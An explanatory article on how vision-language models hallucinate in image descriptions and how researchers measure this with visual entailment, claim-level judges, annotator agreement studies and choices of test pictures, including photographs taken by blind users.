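# Hallucination in image descriptions and its measurement by visual entailment

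## Image descriptions, hallucination and visual entailment

An image description is text that states what a picture shows. It can be a one-sentence caption or several paragraphs that describe a scene object by object. Web authors have long written short descriptions by hand and attached them to pictures as alternative text ("alt text"). AI systems now write descriptions of almost any picture on request, and people use these descriptions to search photo collections, catalogue archives and prepare training data for other AI systems.

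The main users of image descriptions are blind and partially sighted people. Screen-reader software turns the contents of a display into speech or braille, including the alt text of pictures. Phone apps such as Seeing AI and Be My Eyes let the user photograph a letter, a food packet or a street and get a description within seconds. A blind user often has only the description, and so can't catch a mistake by glancing at the picture as a sighted reader can.

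These systems sometimes state things that the image contradicts or at least does not support. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which some visually impaired people preferred descriptions that cover more, while others preferred descriptions that are correct. The paper calls hallucination "an obvious concern" for the second group.

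### How a model writes a description

The describer, the model whose descriptions are under test, is now usually a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. LLaVA, an open model from 2023, has a simple design with three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and computes a feature vector for each one, which is a list of numbers that carries information about what is in that area. A small connecting component converts these vectors to the size that the language model accepts. The language model then processes the converted vectors together with the user's request, as if the image were extra words at the start of the text. The makers of the large commercial models have not published their designs, but they probably work similarly.

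The language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image *I* and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole description is the product of these steps:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid I) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid I, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The image features raise the probability that the next word fits the picture, and the words so far raise the probability of whatever usually follows them in the training text. This second influence, called the language prior, keeps the sentences grammatical and natural, but it also favours things that usually accompany what the picture shows, whether or not they are there. The procedure doesn't check finished words against the picture, and a false word becomes part of the input for every later one. For example, a model that has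 wrongly written "fork" may well go on to say which side of the plate the fork is on.

One captioning model that Rohrbach and colleagues tested produced "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a photograph without a fork. To find the source of such errors, they trained two auxiliary models, one that predicted objects from the image alone and one that predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The text model's top predictions for the last word were fork, spoon and bowl, so the error seems to come from the language prior. The captioning models in the study that hallucinated more also tended to make errors of this kind. The other main cause the researchers considered was misrecognition, where a model mistakes one object for another.

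Those 2018 systems were far weaker than present ones, but the language prior has not gone away. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions about pictures in 20 categories, with the pictures removed. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. *MIRAGE* distinguishes this effect from hallucination in the usual sense because there was no picture to misdescribe. It is still good evidence that a model can write fluent visual detail from text patterns alone.

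### From textual to visual entailment

To count hallucinations, a tester needs a rule for deciding whether an image supports a sentence. This rule comes from work on textual entailment, a relation between two sentences called the premise and the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if someone who accepts the premise can conclude that the hypothesis is true.

Much of this work builds on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a set of 570,152 sentence pairs introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Crowd workers saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and were asked to write three new captions: one definitely true of the photo (labelled entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field",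 the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a possible one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one.

Two sentences can contradict each other only if we assume they describe the same scene. If one describes a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other a boat sinking in the Atlantic, they conflict only if there was one boat. Asking for captions of a single photo largely resolves this ambiguity. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues also note in their slides on the dataset, *A large annotated corpus of entailments and contradictions*, that the entailments rely on common-sense background assumptions, so the labels don't follow strict logic. When four more workers labelled about a tenth of the pairs, all five labels agreed in only 58% of cases, though at least three agreed in 98%.

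*Visual Entailment* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2019) replaces the premise with an image. The image entails a sentence if it is enough to establish that the sentence is true. The task keeps the three labels, which are more plainly called supported, contradicted and undecided. The examples below come from *e-SNLI-VE* (Do, Camburu and colleagues, 2020), a corrected version of the dataset with written explanations.

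| Verdict | Label in research papers | The image is enough to conclude that the sentence is | Photograph | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Entailment | true | A man cooking in his apartment | An Asian man is cooking. |
| Contradicted | Contradiction | false | A group of people who are not moving | People are running a marathon. |
| Undecided | Neutral | neither true nor false | The man cooking in his apartment | An Asian man is cooking dumplings. |

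The worker who labelled the last pair explained that the man is cooking but that the picture is not clear enough to make out dumplings. The sentence may be true, but a description that included it would still go beyond what the picture shows.

Xie and colleagues also built the first large dataset for the task, SNLI-VE, without collecting new labels. Nearly all the premises in SNLI are captions from Flickr30k, a collection of 31,783 photographs of everyday scenes, each with five captions by crowd workers. The researchers could therefore replace each caption with its photograph and keep the hypothesis and its agreed label. They then divided the pairs again so that no photograph appears in both the training and the test sets. SNLI-VE has 529,527 pairs for training, 17,858 for validation and 17,901 for testing, with the three labels in nearly equal numbers.

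*Visual Entailment Task for Visually-Grounded Language Learning*, a workshop version by Xie, Lai and colleagues (2018), gives the reason for carrying the labels over. A photograph entails its own caption, so it also entails whatever the caption entails. This argument covers only the entailment label. A photograph contains more than any caption of it, so a sentence that the caption leaves open can be clearly true or false in the picture. Many neutral labels in SNLI-VE are wrong for this reason.

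### Two scores with one name

The phrase "visual entailment accuracy" can refer to two different quantities. One is a score for the describer. It takes the claims in a description, a claim being one statement that can be true or false by itself, and gives the share that the image supports. The other is a score for the judge, the model that gives the verdict on each claim. It gives the share of verdicts that match the labels people gave. Research papers mostly mean the second. It is safer to keep the name visual entailment accuracy for the describer's score and to call the other one judge accuracy:

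$$\text{visual entailment accuracy} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}} \qquad \text{judge accuracy} = \frac{\text{verdicts that match human labels}}{\text{all verdicts}}$$

The published figures on SNLI-VE measure the judge's accuracy. The first model that Xie and colleagues built for the task reached 71%. Guessing would give about 33%, but a classifier that received only the sentence reached 67%, so the image contributed little. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model with 11 billion parameters, on the corrected dataset. The model scored 41% with instructions but no examples, and 83.3% after further training on the task. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) reached 80.3% on SNLI-VE by training a small classifier on the outputs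 of two untuned models. OFA, an older model tuned on the dataset, reached 91.2%.

None of these numbers measures how truthfully the same models would describe images. Crowd workers wrote the test sentences and made about a third of them false on purpose. A model's descriptions have their own proportion of false claims and their own typical mistakes.

A describer's score looks more like the one in *VisExMEM* (Roy, Leiter and Eger, 2026). Their system splits a caption into claims, gives each claim a support value between 0 and 1, and averages these values to score the caption.

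Either quantity can be high while the other is low. Suppose that people have labelled 100 claims in each of two tests:

| | Claims the image supports | Verdicts that match the human labels | Visual entailment accuracy | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 95% | 60% |
| Test 2 | 50 of 100 | 97 of 100 | 50% | 97% |

In Test 1 the describer is good but the judge is poor. A tester who had only the judge's verdicts would report a score between 55% and 65%, because at least 35 of the 40 wrong verdicts must fall on claims that the image supports. In Test 2 the describer is unreliable but the judge is good, and the reported score would be between 47% and 53%, close to the truth. Without the human labels, the tester could easily conclude that the two describers are almost equally reliable.

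### Why researchers turned to checking claims

Earlier scores compared a machine's caption with reference captions that people had written for the same photograph, rewarding overlap in wording or content without using the image itself. In an example from Rohrbach and colleagues, one model generated the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a photograph of a woman on the phone, although there was no bench. Another model's caption described only a woman talking on a cell phone. On CIDEr, a widely used overlap score, the caption with the invented bench got 0.87 and the correct one 0.54.

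Training for such a score could increase hallucination. When developers optimised one captioning model directly for CIDEr, its CIDEr score (multiplied by 100) rose from 107.6 to 117.2, and the share of its captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

As a remedy Rohrbach and colleagues proposed CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, which counts invented objects. It has two forms:

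$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

A program finds the object words in a caption, maps synonyms to a fixed list ("player" becomes "person"), and checks whether each object appears in the human annotations of the photograph or in its reference captions. The bench sentence mentions a person, a phone and a bench, one of which is invented, so its CHAIR*i* is 1/3. On the standard test set, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions contained at least one invented object, depending on the model.

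Unlike the overlap scores, CHAIR measures hallucination directly, but only for a narrow class of statements. It needs photographs that people have already annotated, and the study restricted it to 80 types of object. It also checks only whether objects are present, so the score does not change if a caption calls a blue bus red or says a seated man is running. This limitation matters more now that models write long descriptions full of colours, positions, numbers and actions, rather than one short sentence. CHAIR is still in use, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to descriptions of up to 512 tokens, but it covers only a small part of what those descriptions assert.

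Visual entailment has no such restriction, because the hypothesis can be any sentence. Roy and colleagues check claims about objects, attributes, actions, relations, counts and negations. They argue for checking each claim separately because a single overall rating can hide a wrong count or spatial relation in a description that otherwise matches the picture well.

### The steps of the measurement

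Current systems divide the work in much the same way. In *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), a language model first breaks a caption into simple statements, following an example in which "He is tall, thin, and pale" becomes three sentences. A vision-language model then receives the image and each statement with the question "True or False?", and the statement survives if the probability of "True" exceeds that of "False" by a set margin. The purpose there is to clean up captions, but the same verdicts can serve for a score. A full test of a describer has six steps:

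1. Decide what counts as a hallucination, and in particular how to treat statements that the picture leaves open.
2. Choose the pictures and have the describer describe each of them in response to the same request.
3. Split every description into claims. The bench sentence gives three: there is a woman, the woman is talking on a cell phone, and the woman is sitting on a bench.
4. Give the judge the picture and each claim, and record the verdict: supported, contradicted or undecided.
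5. Have people label a sample of the claims, the gold set, and work out the judge accuracy on it.
6. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims. The bench sentence scores 2 out of 3, or 67%. Report coverage next to it, which is the share of what matters in the image that the description mentions, because a describer that wrote only "There is a woman" would score 100%.

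## Deciding what counts as a hallucination

Before labeling claims, testers must decide how to treat those that the picture neither proves nor rules out, such as that a beach is in Thailand, a man is a teacher or a party is joyful. Two careful people can disagree about such claims even when they see the same things in the photograph. Researchers have treated these claims differently, so their hallucination rates are not directly comparable.

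### Unsupported, or only contradicted

The strict rule treats a claim as a hallucination unless the picture supports it. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* for SHEEP, a dataset of answers to questions about pictures. They asked annotators to mark as a hallucination whatever is "inaccurate, or more specific than it should be, given the provided image".

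The lenient rule counts only contradictions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied it in *SAVAA*, where they used GPT-5-mini to label the hallucinated words in descriptions. Their prompt limits the label to objects that clearly do not exist in the picture, attributes that are provably wrong, and actions or states that are visually impossible. The model must leave a word unlabeled if it is plausible or if the image does not give enough evidence either way.

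A benchmark can also leave undecided statements out of the count. Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) did this in *HalDec-Bench*, a test of judges first released as *AlignBench*. Annotators labelled each sentence correct, incorrect or unknown, and scoring excluded the unknown ones. They used "unknown" for objects too small to recognise and for things that no picture shows, such as a smell or the wind. *What You See is What You Read?* (2023) instead merges neutral and contradicted sentences into a single negative label.

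Suppose a describer writes "This is a beach in Thailand" under a photograph of a generic tropical beach. Mickus and colleagues gave their annotators this sentence as one of their examples. The other verdicts follow from the wording of each rule.

| Rule | Verdict | Effect on the describer's score |
|---|---|---|
| SHEEP | Hallucination ("Thailand") | Counts against it |
| *SAVAA* prompt | No hallucination | Counts in its favour |
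| *HalDec-Bench* | Unknown | None |
| *What You See is What You Read?* | Not aligned with the image | Counts against it |

The choice can reverse a ranking. Take two describers that each make 100 claims:

| | Supported | Contradicted | Undecided | Score, strict | Score, lenient | Score, undecided left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describer A | 80 | 8 | 12 | 80% | 92% | 91% |
| Describer B | 86 | 12 | 2 | 86% | 88% | 88% |

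B wins under the strict rule and A under the other two, although nobody has changed a single verdict.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues defend the lenient rule by arguing that a request such as "Describe the image" invites a natural narrative, so benign elaboration should not count as error. Their examples are less convincing than this argument. An older metric that works much like CHAIR flagged "rocks" where the photograph did show small rocks, and "building" in the phrase "used for building sandcastles". A strict judge with access to the photograph would also have accepted the rocks, and would have found no claim about a building to check. The examples show a weakness of word lists, but they do not settle whether undecided claims should count as hallucinations.

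The argument for the strict rule is that many undecided claims are guesses based on the language prior. Under the lenient rule, a describer can raise its score by adding such guesses. If the tester leaves undecided claims out of the score, the describer can still add them without lowering its score. A reader without the picture also can't tell a plausible guess from an observation. The formula for visual entailment accuracy therefore follows the strict rule. A tester can still apply another rule later if the labels distinguish "contradicted" from "undecided".

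### Inferences, hedges and outside knowledge

Even a strict tester has to allow some inference, because almost no sentence lists only what is visible. Mickus and colleagues accept "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower stands in the background. They reject "The man is a teacher" unless the picture makes it very clear, for example by showing him in front of a classroom of students. They also reject "This restaurant serves Mexican food" if no recognisable food or sign supports it. They accept "He looks sad because he lost his job" if his face and posture show sadness and the picture includes a termination notice and a box of office belongings.

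These examples set a threshold of likelihood that no logical test would reproduce. Zhang, Jing and Gogate (2025), in *Defeasible Visual Entailment*, call a claim defeasible if some further fact, consistent with the picture, would make people think it less likely. One of their photographs shows a brown dog running through a grassy field, and the claim is that a dog chases a rabbit. The claim becomes more likely if we learn that this is a hunting dog, and less likely if we learn that a ball has just bounced. But the Paris claim is also defeasible, since Las Vegas has a copy of the Eiffel Tower. Banning every defeasible claim would force describers to write "a tall lattice tower" and penalise some of the most useful things they can say. If testers instead allowed every probable claim, they would again accept claims that come from the language prior rather than the picture. The practical answer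 is to write down a dozen borderline examples with their verdicts and give them to both the annotators and the judge.

Hedged claims are harder to classify. Mickus and colleagues regard expressions of uncertainty as desirable, so their annotators leave phrases such as "it looks like" unmarked but still judge the claim that follows. In "It looks like a beach in Thailand", the word "Thailand" is still a hallucination. A more lenient tester could exempt the whole sentence, because a word like "possibly" warns the reader, and a rule that ignores such warnings gives developers no reason to train for caution. But a describer could then score 100% by beginning every sentence with "it appears that". Counting hedged claims separately avoids both problems, though it requires reporting a second number.

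One labelled answer from SHEEP shows how the rule works. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026), the report on a contest built on the dataset, includes a model's answer about a protest banner. The model wrote that some symbols "might suggest a critical stance", and none of the three annotators marked this. It also wrote that a yellow smiley face was "potentially symbolizing positive values or demands". All three marked "positive", and two marked the words after it. All three had also marked "smiley", so the face was probably not smiling, and the word "potentially" did not stop annotators from marking an interpretation based on a false observation.

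When a description draws on outside knowledge, a definition of hallucination must specify whether a claim has to be true or has to be visible in the picture. Rawte, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, built their dataset VHILT from news photographs that the New York Times posted on Twitter, and gave annotators the newspaper's text with each picture. The annotators could therefore reject "Brittany, France" for a coast in Newfoundland and "Sergey Brin" for a photograph of Sam Altman. They would presumably have accepted "Newfoundland". A SHEEP annotator would have marked it as a hallucination unless something in the picture identified the place.

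Checking descriptions against outside facts leaves fewer claims undecided and catches confident errors about people and places. But it works only for pictures with a reliable record, and it scores a lucky guess the same as an observation. Visual entailment requires the image to be enough to support a claim, so it makes sense to allow general knowledge, such as where the Eiffel Tower stands, and to exclude facts about the particular photograph that only its caption supplies.

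Whether a person's name counts as a hallucination can depend on who labels the description. A name on a badge is visible evidence, but a famous face supports a name only for those who recognise it. Testers can require readable evidence for every name or, more leniently, accept a famous face as they would a famous building. Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2025), in *ZINA*, a system that finds and corrects hallucinations, treat errors in names as a separate type. They also supply a detailed human-written caption with each picture, because they do not think the image alone allows reliable detection.

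Moods and interpretations often fill the last sentence of a long description. The SHEEP rule accepts "sad" if the face and posture show it. FaithScore, a metric by Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), checks only the descriptive parts of a text, so a remark about atmosphere may never be checked. Zhang, Liu and colleagues print a description of a child on a beach that ends with an atmosphere of "joy and exploration". GPT-5-mini marked "waves" and "lapping" as hallucinated, but not "joy". Leaving moods out keeps the labels more consistent, since people read moods differently. But the test then misses a false "smiling happily" in a family portrait, where the expression may be what the reader most wants to know. A reasonable compromise is to judge emotions that a visible face or posture could show and to leave out general remarks about atmosphere.

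Rawte and colleagues include the omission of key details in their definition of hallucination, although none of their types covers it. Mickus and colleagues ask only whether what the model wrote is true of the image. Their approach is better for a score built on claims, because an omitted detail leaves no claim to judge and so belongs under coverage.

### Types of hallucination

Many studies also sort hallucinations by type. The early scheme distinguished wrong objects, wrong attributes and wrong relations between objects. Later schemes use different categories.

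| Scheme | Types | A cup "on the table" that is really in someone's hand |
|---|---|---|
| Early scheme | Object, attribute, relation | Relation |
| SHEEP | Invention, mischaracterization, misread text, miscounting, other | Mischaracterization |
| ZINA | Object, attribute, number, text, relation, fact (a wrong named person or place) | Relation |
| VHILT | Contextual guessing (unrelated content), identity incongruity (wrong person), geographic erratum (wrong place), visual illusion (distorted scene), gender anomaly, VLM as classifier (entities confused), wrong reading, numeric discrepancy | No obvious type |

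*ZINA* sorts hallucinations into six types. According to its supplement, the researchers took object, attribute and relation from an established caption metric, and text and fact from earlier work on hallucination. In a pilot with 200 samples, they also found frequent errors in numbers and grammar. They added number as the sixth type but left out grammar, because an ungrammatical sentence can still describe the picture correctly.

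Sorting errors into finer categories helps developers see what to repair. Wada and colleagues found that wrong objects made up 30% of the errors in OpenAI's GPT-4o and misread text made up 12%. For the larger of two Qwen models, the shares were 40% and 9%. A single hallucination rate would not show these differences. For someone who mainly photographs letters and packaging, the share of misread text may matter more than the total.

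The drawback is that rare types need large samples. In VisionHall, the dataset behind ZINA, 211 annotators marked errors in about 6,900 descriptions from 12 models. Objects accounted for 42% of the errors, attributes for 31%, numbers for 11%, relations for 9%, facts for 5% and text for 3%. In these proportions, 100 hallucinations would include only three text errors, too few to compare two models.

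Each extra type also adds a boundary for people to disagree about. If a model calls a van a bus, an annotator can say that it invented a bus or misdescribed the van. Mickus and colleagues told annotators to use the second reading, but people still confused invention and mischaracterization most often. In VHILT, the example of "VLM as classifier" is a caption that lists a giraffe, a tiger and a monkey when none of them is in the picture. This could equally be contextual guessing. Rawte and colleagues also allowed only one type per sentence. They illustrate this limitation with an answer that gets both the number and the gender of some people wrong. Their figure labels the gender error "Wrong Reading", while the text calls it "Gender Anomaly".

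Models have similar trouble. In pilot tests for ZINA, models used the "relation" tag for grammatical relations and applied "fact" to entire sentences until the researchers renamed the tags "spatial relation" and "named entities fact".

Visual entailment accuracy does not depend on hallucination types, so a tester can get the verdicts first and then sort only the failed claims by type. Five or six types are probably enough, unless the test has a special purpose. VHILT also ranks its types by severity, which matters only if the score weights some errors more than others.

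### How far people agree: the SHEEP dataset

SHEEP ("a Set of Human-written and Electronic Erroneous Productions") is the most detailed record of how people apply such rules to recent models. It has 20,000 samples, 5,000 each in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Each sample consists of a photograph, a question or request about it and an answer. The photographs come from two collections that researchers designed to provoke mistakes. One pairs pictures with misleading questions, and the other shows things with unusual features, such as a three-legged cat.

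Mickus and colleagues obtained the answers in three ways:

- They drew 2,300 answers per language at random from the output of five open models: Gemma 3, InternVL3, MiniCPM-V 4.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL.
- They chose another 2,300 per language with the help of Gemma 3, which labelled all the outputs in advance so that the rarer types would appear more often.
- They had people write answers with a deliberate mistake, 100 in each language, and translated and corrected these to give 400 per language. Writers had to imitate the style of a model, include one type of mistake per answer and make sure that a reader could discover it from the picture.

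The human-written answers are meant to keep the dataset useful after the five models are out of date.

Twelve annotators per language, mostly European university students, each labelled about 1,250 samples over a month, though one French annotator dropped out. Three annotators independently labelled each sample. They marked the fewest characters that would have to change to make the answer correct, and gave each marked span one of the five types.

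The researchers measured agreement with versions of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the question of whether an answer contains any hallucination at all, they assumed that chance would produce "yes" and "no" equally often. Alpha is then

$$\alpha = 1 - 2D$$

where *D* is the share of pairs of annotators who disagree. The third column of the table uses this formula to turn alpha back into a percentage. The last column covers only the answers in which all the annotators saw a hallucination.

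| Source of the answers | Agreement on presence (alpha) | Pairs of annotators who agree on presence | Agreement on type (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model output | 0.41 | 70.5% | 0.43 |
| Preselected model output | 0.46 | 73% | 0.50 |
| Human-written | 0.57 | 78.5% | 0.63 |

Two trained annotators with the same instructions disagreed almost 30% of the time about whether a randomly drawn model answer contained a hallucination. They agreed less about where it was. The overlap between their marked spans, measured as the number of characters both marked divided by the number either marked, averaged 0.42 on the preselected answers, and 0.31 if the types also had to match.

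Agreement on whether a hallucination was present varied with the language, from 0.32 in French to 0.50 in Chinese, and with the model, from 0.30 for Qwen3-VL to 0.50 for Gemma 3. Agreement was higher still on the human-written answers, most likely because their writers had to plant one mistake that a reader could find, while real hallucinations may be harder to spot. Gemma 3, used as a judge, also labelled the human-written answers most accurately, with 66% of its labels matching at least one annotator, against 46% to 57% on the five models' outputs. A judge's accuracy on planted errors may therefore overstate its accuracy on real ones. The relative order of judges is more consistent. Mickus and colleagues compared ten judges in four languages, and the judges' results on human-written answers correlated with their results on each model's answers at between 0.71 and 0.92.

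Other studies report higher agreement, but their questions were easier. In *What You See is What You Read?*, three crowd workers answered a yes-or-no question about each picture and text, and all three agreed in 80% of cases. For VHILT, Rawte and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa (another measure corrected for chance) of 0.82 on presence. Their four annotators had the newspaper's text to check against, settled the types together after labelling, and labelled output from older models, which made cruder errors. The researchers also excluded hallucinations that fitted none of the eight types. Saito and colleagues score whole sentences because some captions look hallucinated to one annotator and not to another, and they say the problem can be worse for spans and types.

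### What disagreement means for an automatic score

People's labels are the standard for testing a judge, so their disagreement limits what judge accuracy can show. A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that every answer has a correct label and that each annotator independently finds it with probability *a*. Two annotators disagree when exactly one of them is right, so *D* = 2*a*(1 − *a*), which gives

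$$a = \frac{1+\sqrt{\alpha}}{2}$$

For the random model output in SHEEP, *a* is about 82%. A majority vote of three such people is right with probability *a*²(3 − 2*a*), or about 91%. A judge that never made a mistake would therefore match only 91% of the majority labels on this output, but 96% on the human-written answers. Accuracies of 91% on one gold set and 96% on another therefore don't show that a judge did better on the second.

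The model is too simple because not every disagreement is an error. If one annotator accepts "teacher" for a man at a blackboard and another does not, they have different thresholds, and a majority vote only shows which threshold was more common. The figures also apply to whole answers, which may contain a dozen claims. People probably agree more often about a single claim, but a tester has to measure this on the gold set.

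Disagreement among annotators leaves a margin in the describer's score that a larger sample does not remove. Vázquez and colleagues record the share of annotators who marked each character, instead of a single verdict, and the same can be done with claims. Suppose three people label 100 claims, of which 17 are rejected by at least one person and 6 by all three. The visual entailment accuracy is then 94% if only unanimous rejections count and 83% if any rejection counts. Two describers whose scores differ by a point or two within that range may differ only in how often they write claims that annotators disagree about.

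## Choosing the pictures and descriptions to test

A describer's hallucination rate depends on the pictures and prompt used to test it. For example, 2% of a describer's claims might be false on sharp photographs and 20% on blurred ones, with equally many claims per picture. Its overall rate would then be 5.6% if a fifth of the test pictures were blurred, and 11% if half were. Both figures are correct, but each is useful only to people whose photographs are blurred about that often.

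The best test pictures come from the people who will use the describer. Testers who can't get these pictures usually turn to published collections, each of which makes some mistakes easy to find and others almost impossible to find.

### Ordinary photographs and the decade study

Many tests use MS-COCO, a collection of everyday web photographs with human captions and object labels. Its results can be compared with years of earlier ones, but most of its scenes are simple and typical, so the language prior is usually right. For example, a describer that assumes every cat has four legs will rarely be wrong.

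Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, compared nine describers from 2017 to 2025 on 100 random MS-COCO photographs and 100 film stills. Research assistants chose the stills for social situations that take some reasoning to understand, such as a chuckling nurse giving a boy an injection. Four of the describers were older captioning models. The other five were general vision-language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. The researchers looked for five types of error:

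- Detection: the model misses an object that matters to the scene.
- Recognition: it misidentifies an object, for example taking a doorway for a mirror.
- Hallucination: it mentions an object that is not there, such as a frisbee.
- Scene understanding: it recognises an important object but leaves it out of the description.
- Spatial dependence: its description depends on different parts of the picture than people's descriptions do. The researchers tested this by covering a third of the picture at a time.

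The older models hallucinated significantly more on the film stills than on MS-COCO. The newer ones made very few hallucination errors on either set, and only spatial dependence errors remained a notable problem.

This is real progress, but it does not show that nearly every claim by a current describer is true. The study counted only objects as hallucinations. When a Gemini model mistook a wall lamp for a second gun, the study classed this as a recognition error, although "there is a second gun" is false under visual entailment. The written criteria also count wrongly classified objects as hallucinations for the older models but not for the newer ones, which exaggerates the fall in hallucinations. The prompt also gave the newer models few chances to make errors, because it asked for a best guess in one sentence, without objects that don't help to explain the scene.

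A model may have trained on a public photograph and its caption, and could then repeat the caption without relying on the image. Murlidaran and Eckstein therefore added 100 pictures that nobody had posted online. The newer models' descriptions of these pictures were again close to human ones, so memorisation probably doesn't explain their success. But this check measured overall similarity to a human description and did not count hallucinations. Other testers can also include some photographs that have never been posted online and report the scores for those separately.

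### Pictures of unusual things

Unusual pictures show how far a description depends on the language prior, because the obvious guess about them is wrong. For *HaloQuest*, Wang, Bingham and colleagues collected 3,157 pictures, both photographs and AI-generated images. Annotators kept those that were odd but comprehensible, such as one of a dog with a newspaper cape. People and language models then wrote 7,748 questions with answers. Some questions have a false premise, such as one that asks the colour of a flag that isn't there. Others ask for a detail that is hard to see, or for something that can't be determined from the picture, such as the name of a city.

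The strongest model in the original test, Gemini 1.5 Pro, correctly answered 91% of the unanswerable questions and 80% of the false-premise questions, but only 57% of the questions about difficult details. These scores are long out of date. The questions also introduce ideas that a plain request for a description would not. For example, a model describing a picture is unlikely to mention a flag unless someone asks about it. To measure visual entailment accuracy, a tester can use the pictures without the questions.

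Generated pictures are easy to make, and newer collections rely on them. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) has 4,698 questions about generated counterintuitive scenes. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between models' scores on generated and real pictures, but the scores on real pictures ranged from 6% to 79%, and almost any two tests would correlate strongly across differences that large. The model BEiT-3 scored 41% on the generated pictures and 26% on the real ones. Real photographs are therefore safer for choosing between two similar describers.

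For *VISaGE*, Frank and Allaway (2025) used only real photographs. They matched 1,601 pictures of exceptions, such as three-legged cats and lionesses (lions without manes), with the same number of typical ones. They asked 11 open models questions like "Does this cat have 4 legs?" Most models did worse on the exceptions, but four did better. Frank and Allaway suspect that the question gave these four a hint, since people rarely ask about a cat's legs unless something is odd about them.

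Matched pairs like these are good for finding out why a describer fails, but they don't show how often it will fail in everyday use, because most cats in ordinary pictures have four legs.

### Small text and photographs taken by blind people

Pictures with small text, such as product labels, test how well a describer reads. Mistakes are easy to prove because a word is either on the label or it isn't. These pictures also reveal errors that a general impression would hide, such as getting the large brand name right and the flavour wrong. But a test made up only of labels gives little evidence of how well the describer handles people, actions or positions.

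VizWiz, a family of datasets, is the usual source of photographs taken by blind people. Many of its pictures are blurred, badly framed, rotated or dark. The captioning set has five human captions per picture, and a companion set records the faults that five crowd workers saw in each one. A third set includes the users' own questions. *HalluPrism* (2026) uses 4,319 examples from it, some with questions that can't be answered from the picture.

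In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) selected 1,859 photographs of household products from a set of 23,431 VizWiz photographs. They recorded each product's type, brand and variety, then checked four models' captions by hand without knowing which model had written each one. The table gives the share of correct captions for the two best models.

| Faults in the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
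|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% |
| All photographs with faults | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% |

The remaining quarter includes captions marked incorrect for leaving out the brand, so it is not a hallucination rate. Some captions did invent products, though. Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as Dole sliced strawberries in syrup, and GPT-4.1 described a badly framed pack of Sprite Zero as Dr Pepper Zero. The prompt's instruction to avoid vague language may have contributed to these errors.

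Garg and colleagues also left out photographs in which they could not identify the product. This gave them a reliable answer for every picture but removed the cases in which a describer should abstain. Such cases are common. In an earlier analysis they cite, only 46% of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages were legible. A test of abstention has to include the illegible ones.

Another approach is to add faults to clear pictures, so that the two versions of each picture differ only in the fault. The effect of a fault depends heavily on the kind of picture. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), rotating scientific charts lowered the quality scores of their descriptions the most, by an average of 19.4 points, while noise made almost no difference. In the VizWiz photographs, rotation alone did less harm than blur or bad framing.

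*Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) had four model configurations, one of them Gemini 3.8 Flash, transcribe 170 diagrams. In three configurations, strong blur changed the number of exact transcriptions by at most one. In the fourth, it cut the number from 139 to 125. Newer models may cope better with blur, but a clean diagram with added blur is also easier to read than a curved can photographed from too close, so pictures with artificial faults can't replace pictures with real ones.

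### Error rates of 2026 models

*CAPEval* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested models available in July 2026 on 300 detailed pictures. People wrote a long caption for each picture and divided it into facts, about 50 per picture. A language model then compared each tested model's description with these facts and marked each fact as correct, wrong or not mentioned. The table shows the share of mentioned facts that were wrong for each kind of picture.

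| Describer | Scenes and objects | People and activities | Text and interfaces | Design and knowledge | All pictures | Facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.1% | 19.6% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 17.5% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.8% | 18.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% | 18.6% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.5% | 18.6% | 21.0% | 72.8% |
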